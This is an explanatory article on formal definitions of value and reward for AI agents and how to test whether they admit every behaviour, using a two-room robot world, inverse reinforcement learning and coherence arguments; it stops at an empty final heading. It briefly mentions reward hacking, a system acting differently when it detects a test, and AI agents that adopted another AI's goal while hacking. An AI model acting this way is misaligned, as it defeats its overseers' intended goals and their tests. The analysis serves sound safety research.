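# Formal definitions of value and reward for AI agents, and how to test whether they admit too much

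## Formal definitions of value and how they can admit too much

A formal definition of value states mathematically what an agent values, or which outcomes are valuable. In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as an animal, a robot or a trading program. Economists describe the preferences of people and firms with utility functions, and engineers write reward functions to train AI systems. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing harm, also want to use such definitions to find out what, if anything, an existing system pursues.

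Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, asks for definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure an AI system's goals, or its lack of them. Levine cites the July 2026 hacking of the site Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took on a goal that came from another AI agent, not a human. But Levine accepts the ordinary objection that the goal belongs to the human operator when the software is a calculator or compiler. A usable definition therefore has to attribute goals to some software and not to other software, and it is easy to write one that attributes goals to all software.

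Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, gives a similar reason for wanting the concept. *Agent* lists a representation of values as one of an agent's five parts, along with a boundary, input and output channels, a model of the world and a mechanism for choosing actions. Dovetail regards these properties as a major source of the danger in AI systems, so a definition of values that fits any object would do little to help find the dangerous systems.

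### The two-room world

A simple example is a robot that is always in one of two rooms, room 1 or room 2. At each step it either stays or switches rooms, and both actions always succeed. It receives a reward of 1 for each step that ends in room 1 and 0 for each step that ends in room 2.

A state is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. Here the state is the room the robot is in. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action, or its action probabilities, for each state or history. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies that pick one definite action in each state (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026, *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*), so the two-room world has four such policies.

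A reward function gives a number to each state, or to each state and action, and the numbers add up over time. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto make a large claim for such sums in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from numerical rewards. Under their "reward hypothesis", everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. A plain sum causes trouble if the robot runs for ever, because a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity. The usual remedy is the discounted return, in which later rewards count for less:

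G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

| Action in room 1 | Action in room 2 | Return starting in room 1 | Return starting in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay | switch | 10 | 10 |
| stay | stay | 10 | 0 |
| switch | switch | 4.74 | 5.26 |
| switch | stay | 0 | 0 |

The robot that always switches collects rewards of 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on if it starts in room 1, for a discounted sum of 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74. If it starts in room 2, the 1 comes first and the sum is 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The best policy is to stay in room 1 and switch in room 2. It earns 1 at every step, for a discounted sum of 10, and no policy can do better because no single reward exceeds 1. Sutton and Barto call these expected returns the values of the states. A value in this sense is a forecast of reward,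 whether or not the reward measures anything worth having.

A utility function gives a number to a whole outcome or history. The discounted return is one example, but utility functions can also express preferences that rewards on rooms can't. For example, one utility function gives 1 to every history in which the robot visits both rooms and 0 to every other history. No pair of fixed rewards for the two rooms reproduces that ranking. A history spent wholly in room 1 and an equally long one spent wholly in room 2 both get 0, so the two rewards would have to be equal, and then all histories of that length would score the same.

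The classic argument for utility functions is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences among lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. As Levine presents it, the theorem has four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries. Its preferences contain no cycles. Small changes in probability do not abruptly reverse them. If it prefers lottery A to lottery B, it also prefers a given chance of A, with lottery C otherwise, to an equal chance of B, with C otherwise. An agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function, which is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

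An agent's attitudes to risk determine the utilities it assigns to outcomes. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, then an outcome the agent finds exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst has utility 0.7. A ranking of outcomes doesn't contain this information. As Dovetail points out in *Values*, an agent with only a ranking has no way to choose between a safe, neutral outcome and a gamble that may turn out well or badly.

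### What a system values and which outcomes are valuable

A formal definition of value can describe what a system values or which outcomes are valuable, and it can be right about one and wrong about the other. Levine describes a content recommender whose makers intend it to benefit its users, but leave "benefit" undefined and measure success by the time users spend on the platform. Time on the platform may accurately describe what the recommender pursues, but it is a poor definition of benefit, because material that leaves people angry, misinformed or addicted also holds their attention. A correct definition of benefit, in turn, would be a poor description of what that recommender pursues.

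We cannot determine what a trained system values just from the reward function that engineers used in training. Levine warns that such a system often fails to adopt the reward as its own goal, especially when it runs in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. Levine also reports that, without further assumptions, the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal and a world model. Suppose the robot stays in room 1 and switches in room 2. It may want room 1 and know how the actions work, or it may want room 2 and have a world model in which "stay" moves it and "switch" keeps it in place.

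### Overgeneration and undergeneration

Philosophers test definitions with counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) distinguishes definitions that have no actual counterexamples from those that have no possible ones. The second standard is more demanding, and it suits AI better because the systems that matter most may not exist yet.

A definition overgenerates over systems when it attributes values to systems that have none. One example is a definition on which a system wants an outcome whenever no other course of action would have served that outcome better. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, imagine a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. All routes are equally good, so even a random walk counts as an optimal search, and the definition implies that the mouse wants cheese whatever it does. It implies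 the same of a stone in the mouse's place. Rajcic and Søgaard are criticising a published measure of goal-directedness, the degree to which pursuit of a goal explains a system's behaviour. They acknowledge that MacDermott and colleagues, who introduced the measure, had already proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. The example therefore counts more against the simple definition, which lacks this restriction, than against the published measure.

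Overgeneration over outcomes is the error of counting worthless or harmful outcomes as valuable. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) describes an AI system that measures its success by the number of smiling faces it perceives, because happy people tend to smile. A wall of photographs of smiling faces would score well on that measure without making anyone happy.

A definition undergenerates when it fails to cover genuine cases of valuing or of value. Dovetail holds that most things one could call agents have no genuine utility function and represent their values in some other way, so a definition that requires an explicit utility function leaves them out. A definition that requires only that preferences fit some utility function still excludes many people. In a problem that the economist Maurice Allais presented in 1953, many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a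 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Writing u for utility, the first choice requires 0.11u($1m) to exceed 0.10u($5m) + 0.01u($0), and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function fits both choices, even though people who make them still value money.

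A defender may answer that a formal definition need not match every ordinary judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a definition an explication, which matches some central uses of a term and stipulates the rest. For example, set theorists' definition of an ordered pair has odd consequences, but these do no harm because the definition does everything mathematicians need from ordered pairs. The reply is fair, but it works only if odd results, such as those about a mouse or a stone, don't make the definition unfit for its intended use.

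One intended use of a definition of value is to predict behaviour. If all four policies in the table satisfy a definition of "values something", learning that a robot satisfies it rules out none of them and so doesn't help predict what the robot will do next. If only the best policy satisfies "values room 1", learning that the robot satisfies this definition rules out the other three. The extreme case of a definition that rules out too little is a vacuous one, which every system or behaviour satisfies. It would give the same answer for a dangerous AI system as for a pocket calculator.

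The other use is to direct an optimiser, a system that searches for whatever scores highest. Suppose the owner of the two rooms chose the reward because she wants the robot to carry parcels from room 2 to room 1. A robot that starts in room 1 and shuttles back and forth delivers a parcel on every second step and earns 4.74, but one that never leaves room 1 earns 10 without delivering anything. Sutton and Barto give a chess example, in which a program rewarded for taking pieces may find a way to take them even if that means losing the game. Researchers call this reward hacking. A search for the maximum can find bad outcomes that a person might miss when applying the same faulty definition to a few ordinary cases.

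### Mutual information and description length

Some proposals construct value, or the evidence for it, from two quantities in information theory. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, build it from entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about a variable. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and Y is then

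I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains, on average, after one learns X.

The robot starts in room 1 and chooses stay or switch by a fair coin toss. Before the action is known, both rooms are equally likely to be next, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information between action and next room is 1 bit, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If the mechanism instead does the opposite of the chosen action a quarter of the time, knowing the action still leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information falls to 0.19 bits. If someone locks the door between the rooms, the mutual information falls to zero.

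This calculation doesn't use the rewards, so exchanging them would change none of the figures. The quantity is also symmetric, so the action carries exactly as much information about the next room as the next room does about the action. Empowerment, the largest mutual information that an agent can create between its actions and later states, uses the same formula. Harwood and colleagues instead measure the mutual information between the optimal policy and the environment. They start from complete ignorance of how actions change the state, and prove that for any reward that is not the same in every state, learning which policy is optimal conveys exactly n log₂ m bits about an environment with n states and m actions. With two rooms and two actions that is 2 bits, enough to single out one of four equally likely policies.

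The description length of an object, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that produces it in a fixed programming language. It applies to a single object and requires no probabilities. In *Algorithmic Information Theory*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) give the example of a string of 10,000 ones. A program for it needs only a short instruction to print ones and the number 10,000, which takes 14 binary digits. A string of 10,000 coin tosses almost always needs a program about as long as the string, since fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description more than 10 bits shorter than the string. The same is true of policies. In a world of 10,000 rooms with two actions, stay and switch, a policy is a list of 10,000 entries. A one-line program can produce the list if every entry is "stay", but a list filled in by coin tosses almost always needs a program about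 as long as the list.

Description length has two limitations as a basis for a definition. First, it depends on the programming language, though switching languages changes it by at most a constant that depends only on the two languages. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but in the two-room world, where 2 bits are enough to tell the four policies apart, it can decide which policy counts as the simplest. Second, no program can compute the description length of every string, so in practice people use the length of the output from a compression program such as gzip.

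To test a proposed definition, we first decide which of the two questions it answers and choose trivial systems, such as a stone or a thermostat, to try it on. We then check whether every behaviour satisfies the definition, which would make it vacuous, and check any information measure that links actions to world states. Two possible repairs are to require that a goal explain behaviour more simply than a list of responses would, and to require that actions influence the goal. In the remaining tests, we look for the outcomes that the definition rates highest, examine definitions of value as choice and control, and use engineers' reward functions to score systems that do nothing.

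## Fixing what is claimed and choosing the test systems

We can test a definition only if we know beforehand what evidence would count against it. The claim "the robot values room 1" is too loose to test. If the robot ends up in room 2, a defender can reply that it values room 1 only slightly, or that the real agent is the robot plus the door. So we specify in advance what the numbers are assigned to, what the user has to supply, and whether the definition specifies a reward or only requires that one exist.

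### Naming a reward or claiming that one exists

Suppose we say that a system values room 1 if its policy is optimal from either room under a reward of 1 for room 1 and 0 for room 2. Only one of the four policies in the two-room world qualifies. If we instead say that a system values something when *some* reward function makes its policy optimal, and rewards may depend on the action as well as the room, all four policies qualify. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct such a reward function for any policy, by assigning +1 to the action the policy picks and −1 to any other. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always switches then earns 10, the highest possible total.

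The "some reward" definition rules out half the policies if rewards may depend only on the room the robot enters and must differ between the rooms. A robot that always switches keeps leaving the better room, and one that always stays never leaves the worse room if it starts there. The two remaining policies are to go to room 1 and stay there, or to go to room 2 and stay there. If the rewards didn't have to differ, a reward of zero everywhere would admit every policy. The definition also rules out no policies when rewards may depend on both the room and the action.

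We also need to say when two answers are the same. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that reward numbers have meaning only through the preferences they express. Rewards of 7 and 2 for the two rooms rank the four policies the same way as rewards of 1 and 0. If a measure of how much the robot values room 1 gives different results for these two pairs, the difference reflects only how the preferences are written.

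### Goals that rewards on states leave out

Attaching rewards to states keeps a definition from admitting everything, but it also excludes some genuine goals. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats a task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function expresses the task if all the acceptable policies are optimal and all the others earn less. The paper proves that some environments have tasks that no reward on states and actions can express.

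The two-room world has such a task. Suppose the owner runs two copies of the robot and wants them to end up in the same room, wherever they start, but doesn't care which room. Both copies could head for room 1, or both could head for room 2. Any reward that makes these two policies optimal from either room makes both actions optimal in both rooms. "Always stay" and "always switch" are then optimal too, but robots that start in different rooms never meet under either policy. The owner can fix this by expanding the state to record where both robots are and rewarding them for being together.

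These failures aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random tasks for each setting they tried, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, rewards could express only some of the tasks, and the share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists, so a user can check a particular case instead of relying on the general theorem.

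Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what Sutton and Barto's hypothesis requires. They take a goal to be a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. If the preference meets the four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, a suitable reward always exists, provided that it may depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is simply the amount by which that step raises the history's utility. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Write t·h for the history h with the step t placed in front of it. The condition then amounts to

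u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is a discount that may vary from step to step. Putting the same step in front of two histories has to shrink the gap between their utilities by the factor γ(t), or leave it unchanged.

The goal of visiting both rooms breaks this condition. A history spent wholly in room 1 and one spent wholly in room 2 both have utility 0. If a step t in room 1 is added to the start of each, the first still has utility 0, but the second now visits both rooms and has utility 1. The equation would then require r(t) to be both 0 and 1, so no reward on single steps can express this goal, whatever the discount.

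Other goals break the original four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a single reward leaves no room for values that a person cannot compare, and Bowling and colleagues give justice and mercy as a possible example. Goals with limits can reverse a preference between two plans when both are mixed with the same alternative in the same proportion. Suppose the owner wants as many deliveries as possible with at most 0.5 expected breakages. She prefers a plan with 2 deliveries and no breakages to one with 10 deliveries and 1 breakage. If each plan is replaced by a coin toss between that plan and doing nothing, the first gives 1 expected delivery and the second gives 5, with 0.5 expected breakages. The second is now within her limit, so she prefers it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this argument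 to animals, whose various drives have separate target levels.

A defender of the reward hypothesis could say that such preferences are irrational and shouldn't count as goals, but then the definition has to exclude them in advance. The defender has a better case against one of Abel and colleagues' own examples, a task that accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what it does in a state the agent never reaches. As Bowling and colleagues note, the two policies produce identical histories, so a goal that concerns what happens can't distinguish them.

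Richer formalisms close many of these gaps. According to *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), temporal logic and reward machines can each rank the policies in a two-state world in a way that ordinary rewards cannot. Temporal logic describes whole sequences of events, and reward machines keep a record of earlier events. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that several rewards used together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. But if they can characterise any such set, finding that they characterise a particular one tells us nothing about it. A definition with a wide domain is safe only if it also specifies which rewards count.

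### Value over whole possible worlds

*ACI#8*, a forum post on a proposal called Algorithmic Common Intelligence, widens the domain much further. It defines the value of a possible world as the probability that it is the right thing to do. A possible world is a string of bits that describes the past, present and sometimes future of everything, including the agent. The user supplies examples of right conduct, and Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that favours short programs, estimates how likely a new world is to belong with them. If "0101010101" is an example, a longer alternating string gets a high value, because the same program probably produces both.

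The advantage is that value can depend on history. The third apple in an hour gives less satisfaction than the first, though the apples are alike. One could instead add the eater's hunger or memories to the state, but according to the post, the more a state includes, the less often it recurs and the less evidence there is about its value. In the comments, a reader compares the proposal to Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which utilities attach to propositions. The author replies that Jeffrey starts from given preferences, while this proposal derives them from examples.

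The definition therefore gets nearly all its content from the examples, and the post doesn't restrict what can serve as one. If the user supplies a record of a stone lying still, worlds in which the stone lies still count as valuable. The definition can't be tested until the user has fixed the examples and the programming language.

### The goal, the boundary and the rest of the frame

Even a definition that names the reward leaves choices to the user, such as how finely to describe the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how we could distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it by a certain margin. A player who wins easily fits both descriptions.

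Another choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its surroundings. For example, a robot's controller might send the signal "switch" at every step, while a latch on the door holds the robot back whenever it is in room 1. The boundary then determines which policy the agent has, even though the physical events are the same. If the latch is part of the agent, the agent stays in room 1 and switches in room 2, which is the best policy if the goal is to be in room 1. If the latch is part of the surroundings, the agent always sends "switch", whatever its input.

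Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every verdict about agency depends on choices like this. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They then argue that we can't apply any of the four without making a further choice:

- **Boundary.** A stick in someone's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings.
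- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent can depend on which variables the modeller included.
- **Goal.** Every system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. We need some principle to separate meaningful goals from these.
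- **Adaptation.** A policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output is enough. It isn't adaptive if the rule itself has to change.

A reference frame consists of these four choices. Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave an exact definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. They call the choices arbitrary, but their examples show only that several choices are available, not that all are equally good. They also suggest choosing frames by how well the frames predict or explain.

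*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) tries to avoid this dependence on an observer by requiring that the system determine its own goals. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues against inferring agency from behaviour alone, because that makes behaviour the de facto mark of agency, and examines the underlying mechanisms instead. Both approaches could leave the user fewer choices, but someone still has to decide which physical parts to examine and in how much detail.

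A tester should therefore report the frame along with the verdict, and compare systems only within the same frame. It also helps to repeat the test with another reasonable frame. The verdict on the robot with the latch changes when the boundary moves. If the verdict on a stone changes as easily, the definition leaves too much unspecified.

### The test systems

The table lists the verdicts we expect before we calculate anything. Here, a system "values" an outcome if pursuit of that outcome explains what the system does, whether or not it feels anything.

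| Test system | What it does | Expected verdict | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Never acts | Values nothing | Giving goals to a system with no options |
| Fixed response | Always switches rooms | Values nothing | Accepting any behaviour that some reward fits |
| Random chooser | Tosses a coin at each step | Values nothing | Confusing effects on the world with preferences |
| Copying wire | Repeats its input as its output | Values nothing | Confusing the flow of information with valuing |
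| Lookup table | Follows a list of responses filled in by coin tosses | Values nothing | Confusing a complicated rule with a purpose |
| Reward minimiser | Leaves room 1 and stays in room 2 | Values something, but not room 1 | Recognising only success at the named reward |
| Thermostat | Turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm | Contested | None by itself |
| Trained game player | Finds winning moves in unfamiliar positions | Values winning | Leaving out genuine cases |

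The list needs systems that value something, because a definition under which nothing has values would pass a test of only stones and wires. The reward minimiser is useful because it behaves as consistently as the best policy, even though it earns 0 from either room and so looks like a complete failure.

The lookup table needs to be tested in a larger world, because in a small one a table filled in by coin toss can easily match the best policy by chance. With two rooms and two actions, one such table in four is the best policy for room 1, but with ten rooms, two actions and a single best policy, the chance falls to one in 1,024. The way someone fills in the table also matters. A table that listed a chess program's move for every position would play exactly as the program does, so a definition based only on behaviour has to classify both the same way. Anyone who thinks they should be classified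 differently needs a definition that refers to the system's internal workings.

### The dispute over thermostats

Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI extend agency to systems this simple. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) sets a minimum requirement for agents that a thermostat does not meet, because it compares the temperature with its set point but cannot revise anything.

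Philosophers have an older dispute about what makes it true that a system has beliefs and goals. Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means treating a system as a rational holder of beliefs and goals in order to predict what it will do. According to the London Review of Books' *Dennett’s Ark*, he sometimes treats a thermostat this way. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, spells out such an account, in which the thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees and wanted it to be at 65. Dennett, in *True Believers*, describes two opposing views of what makes such accounts true. A realist thinks having a belief is like having a virus, an objective fact about what is inside someone, while an interpretationist thinks it is more like having style or talent. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum summary of Dennett's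 chapter, recommends that people in AI safety ask how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, instead of whether it is one.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett accepts that a thermostat illustrates the pattern of belief, desire and action, but he denies that it has beliefs and desires. Everything it does follows from one mechanism, a switch that closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. That explanation doesn't need to mention a goal of 68 degrees. Under Bennett's "unity condition", goals are genuine only if they bring together behaviour that no single mechanical rule covers. An animal that runs, climbs, digs or keeps still to get food, in response to many different sights and smells, meets the condition. A chameleon's feeding doesn't meet it if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explains how it feeds.

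Christopher Peacocke objected that the condition would deny intentions to a creature with only one way of catching flies. Bennett replies that if the creature makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, we have little intuitive reason to credit it with intentions, but if it responds to a wide variety of clues, it meets the condition. He also treats this as a matter of degree, with many intermediate cases. A trained game player meets his condition, as expected, since the positions in which it finds a winning move needn't share any simple visible feature.

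*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews attempts by biologists and philosophers in the mid-twentieth century to define goal-directed systems. Ernest Nagel required that a system reach its goal from various starting points and by various routes, and that it compensate for disturbances. A thermostat does this to some extent, but so does a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, so Nagel added another requirement to exclude the marble. Ernst Mayr looked instead for an internal program that guides the process, but Nagel objected that this would count the knee reflex as goal-directed.

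Okasha concludes that definitions based on behaviour have failed, because no single one manages to exclude the marble, pick out a single goal, and allow for a salmon that heads for a stream that has dried up. He doubts that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, since tissue repair, migration and writing an article work in different ways, and people tend to see purposes where there are none. He thinks the most promising common feature is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. A thermostat's set point might count as such a state, so whether a thermostat is goal-directed would remain contested.

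For a disputed case like the thermostat, we should record the result and whose view it matches, rather than pass or fail the definition. If the thermostat has a goal under the definition, the result matches a generous reading of Dennett; if it doesn't, the result matches Bennett. Comparisons between systems are more informative, because people who disagree about thermostats can still agree that a working one should score no lower than a broken one that always gives the same output, and no higher than a trained game player.

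We can also vary the case by letting the thermostat close windows, draw blinds and ask people to shut the door, choosing whichever will work. Each added ability makes a single mechanical rule less adequate as a description of the thermostat, and we can learn which features a definition depends on by seeing when the thermostat's classification changes. How much that classification matters depends on what the definition is for. Someone who screens software for dangerous goals can tolerate a low positive score for a thermostat, but not a score as high as that of an AI agent that breaks into other computers.

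## Checking whether every behaviour satisfies the definition

Once the definition and the frame are fixed, we can check whether any behaviour could fail the definition. For example, the definition "a system values something if its behaviour is optimal for some reward function R" is vacuous if every possible behaviour is optimal for some permitted R. We can prove this by showing how to construct such an R from an arbitrary behaviour, or disprove it by finding one behaviour that is not optimal for any permitted R.

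### Two rewards that fit any behaviour

The problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from a system's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of notes on their paper, explains that these always include the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy earns 0 under that reward, so none can do better than the observed one. In his lecture slides, Mario Martin makes the same point about any constant reward. If every step gives a reward of 1, for example, all four policies in the two-room world earn 10.

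The obvious fix is to ban constant rewards, but Ng and Russell went further. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes how they treated the choice of reward as an optimisation problem, favouring rewards under which a single departure from the policy reduces the total discounted reward as much as possible. Suppose entering room 1 gives a reward of 1 and entering room 2 gives 0. A robot that makes one wrong move and then returns to the best policy gets 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 instead of 10, a loss of 1, whereas under a constant reward it would lose nothing.

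This repair does not rule out the behaviour-copying reward, which is given for whatever action the policy picks. If the reward is 1 for that action and 0 for any other, one departure from the policy lowers the reward by 1, as it does under the reward for room 1.

A ban on constant rewards doesn't exclude even a robot that chooses by tossing a coin. Suppose the robot gets 1 for staying in room 1, 10 for leaving it, 0 for staying in room 2 and −9 for leaving that, with a discount factor of 0.9. Every policy earns a total of 10 from room 1, because staying gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 and leaving gives 10 + 0.9 × 0. Every policy earns 0 from room 2, because staying gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 and leaving gives −9 + 0.9 × 10. The reward isn't constant, but the robot's choices don't affect its total, so tossing a coin is optimal. The ban therefore has to cover every reward under which all policies are optimal.

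### Counting the policies in the two-room world

If the reward depends only on which room the robot enters and must differ between the two rooms, only two of the four policies are optimal for some reward. If the reward may also depend on the action, all four policies are optimal for some reward.

| Action in room 1 | Action in room 2 | Unequal rewards on the room entered | Rewards on room and action | Unequal rewards on the room entered, seen only from room 1 |
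|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | switch | Optimal if room 1 pays more | Optimal for some reward | Looks optimal |
| switch | stay | Optimal if room 2 pays more | Optimal for some reward | Looks optimal |
| stay | stay | Never optimal | Optimal for some reward | Looks optimal |
| switch | switch | Never optimal | Optimal for some reward | Never optimal |

A definition that excludes half the policies in one world can exclude almost none in another. Suppose there are ten rooms and the robot can go straight from any room to any other, or stay. A policy names a destination for each room, so there are ten billion policies. Nearly all of them leave out at least one room as a destination. Such a policy is optimal if that room has a reward of 0 and every other room has a reward of 1. Only the 3,628,800 policies that use every room as a destination fail, which is fewer than 4 in 10,000. If the definition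 instead requires one room to be better than all the others, only ten policies pass.

The two-room results match most of the verdicts we expected for the test systems. A system that always switches rooms fails, and so does one that tosses a coin. The reward minimiser passes as a system that values room 2. A stone fails if we model it as a robot that could switch rooms but never does. But if we give it only one possible action, its only policy is optimal for every reward, so it passes. To exclude the stone in that case, the definition needs another condition, such as a requirement that actions influence the goal.

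The copying wire also satisfies the definition. Suppose a sensor sends "stay" in room 1 and "switch" in room 2, and a wire carries the signal to the motor. The wire only repeats its input, but the resulting behaviour is the best policy for room 1. So a definition can rule out some behaviours and still admit too many systems.

### What we miss when we see only part of the behaviour

The last column of the table shows what happens if we only watch each robot start in room 1. If a robot always stays where it is, it earns 10, the same as the best policy. We would have to start it in room 2 to find out that it stays there too. Someone who only watched it start in room 2 would conclude that it values room 2.

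The problem is worse if we see only one history and allow utility functions over whole histories. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that any observed history fits a utility function that ranks it above all others. A robot that starts in room 1 and makes ten moves has 1,024 possible histories, and every one satisfies the definition. The utility function doesn't help us predict the eleventh move, because we can extend it to favour whichever move the robot makes.

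A definition based on policies requires evidence about what the system would do in situations it hasn't met. We can often get this evidence for software by restarting it from different states. It is harder to get for a person, or for a system that behaves differently when it detects a test.

### Shah's argument about coherence and goals

Vacuity matters for a well-known argument about advanced AI, called a coherence argument. Bales (2023) sets out a version in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* Suppose an agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It has an apple again but has lost three pennies. According to the argument, capable AI systems will avoid such losses, so their preferences will meet conditions like those of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and they will behave as if they maximised expected utility.

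The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this conclusion doesn't show that such systems will have goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply, summarises his argument in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility function therefore doesn't make a system goal-directed. Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. It perfectly maximises the utility function that gives 1 to whatever its twitches actually cause and 0 to anything else, but it isn't trying to twitch as often as possible, a goal that could make it dangerous.

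Even the fruit trader can count as a maximiser. Bales points out that the trader's utilities may depend on time, so that it prefers a banana to an apple at the first trade, a carrot to a banana at the second and an apple to a carrot at the third. Preferences described this way contain no cycle.

Shah concludes that advanced AI may well have goals, but that coherence alone doesn't establish that it will, so the argument needs a further premise about what the system cares about. Bales agrees that we have to restrict the utility functions, and adds that we have to restrict the system's beliefs too. Otherwise, any policy can fit the same goal if we attribute a suitably mistaken world model to the system. For example, a robot that always switches rooms could want to be in room 1 and believe that "switch" leads there from either room. Each of the other three policies also fits that goal, given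 a suitable belief about where the actions lead.

Restrictions also have to be true of the systems in question. Bales suggests that we might learn about them from current training methods, or argue that capable systems will have fairly simple utility functions. But the argument was originally attractive because it seemed to predict the behaviour of future AI from very few assumptions. With these restrictions added, most of the prediction comes from what we assumed about the AI's goals.

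### Restricting utility to final states

One reply to Shah is that coherence arguments were always about utility over something specific. The forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* makes this precise for a world without chance, where only the state at a final time T has value. The policy may depend on the time as well as the state. The post proves that some policies are optimal only when all final states have equal value, and it identifies those policies by their choices.

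"Always stay" is one of these policies. From room 1 the robot could end in room 2 but ends in room 1, so room 1 must be worth at least as much as room 2. From room 2 it makes the opposite choice, so room 2 must be worth at least as much as room 1, and the two values must be equal. In larger worlds, one pair of choices can force final states X and Y to have equal value while another does the same for Y and Z, which makes all three equal. The theorem excludes exactly those policies for which such equalities together force every final state to have the same value.

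How much the theorem excludes depends on how far away the goal is. A ten-step policy for the two-room world uses one of four rules at each step, which gives 1,048,576 policies. Exactly half of them are optimal for some unequal final values, because only the last rule matters. The robot can reach either room in one step, so it can wander for nine steps and still end in the better one. If it took five steps to reach the better room, its earlier choices would matter too. The post compares this to electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges will produce it, but the possible fields are much more limited where there are no charges. Similarly, the theorem restricts behaviour most when the agent acts long before the outcome it cares about.

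Two other common objections to coherence arguments don't apply to the theorem. Its proof involves no trades, so it doesn't matter whether anyone would try to exploit the system. The theorem also extends to systems that are only nearly optimal. For these, an inconsistent pair of choices shows that two values are within some margin ε of each other, rather than equal.

The restriction excludes goals about the route, such as visiting both rooms or delivering parcels along the way. The post acknowledges that if we can freely choose the rewards at earlier steps, every policy is again optimal for some choice of rewards. It also acknowledges that the proof fails when the agent is uncertain which state it is in, as most real agents are.

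The definition can also become vacuous again if the final state records the past. Suppose the robot logs every move, and the log is part of the state. We can then value each final state by subtracting one point for every logged move that departs from the robot's policy. This is a utility function over final states, and it makes the robot's policy optimal, whatever that policy is. So restricting utility functions to final states works only if the description of the final state leaves out most of the past. Physical states often preserve traces of how they came about, so the user of the definition has to decide which details count, and a critic can question that choice.

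### Restricting utility to simple explanations

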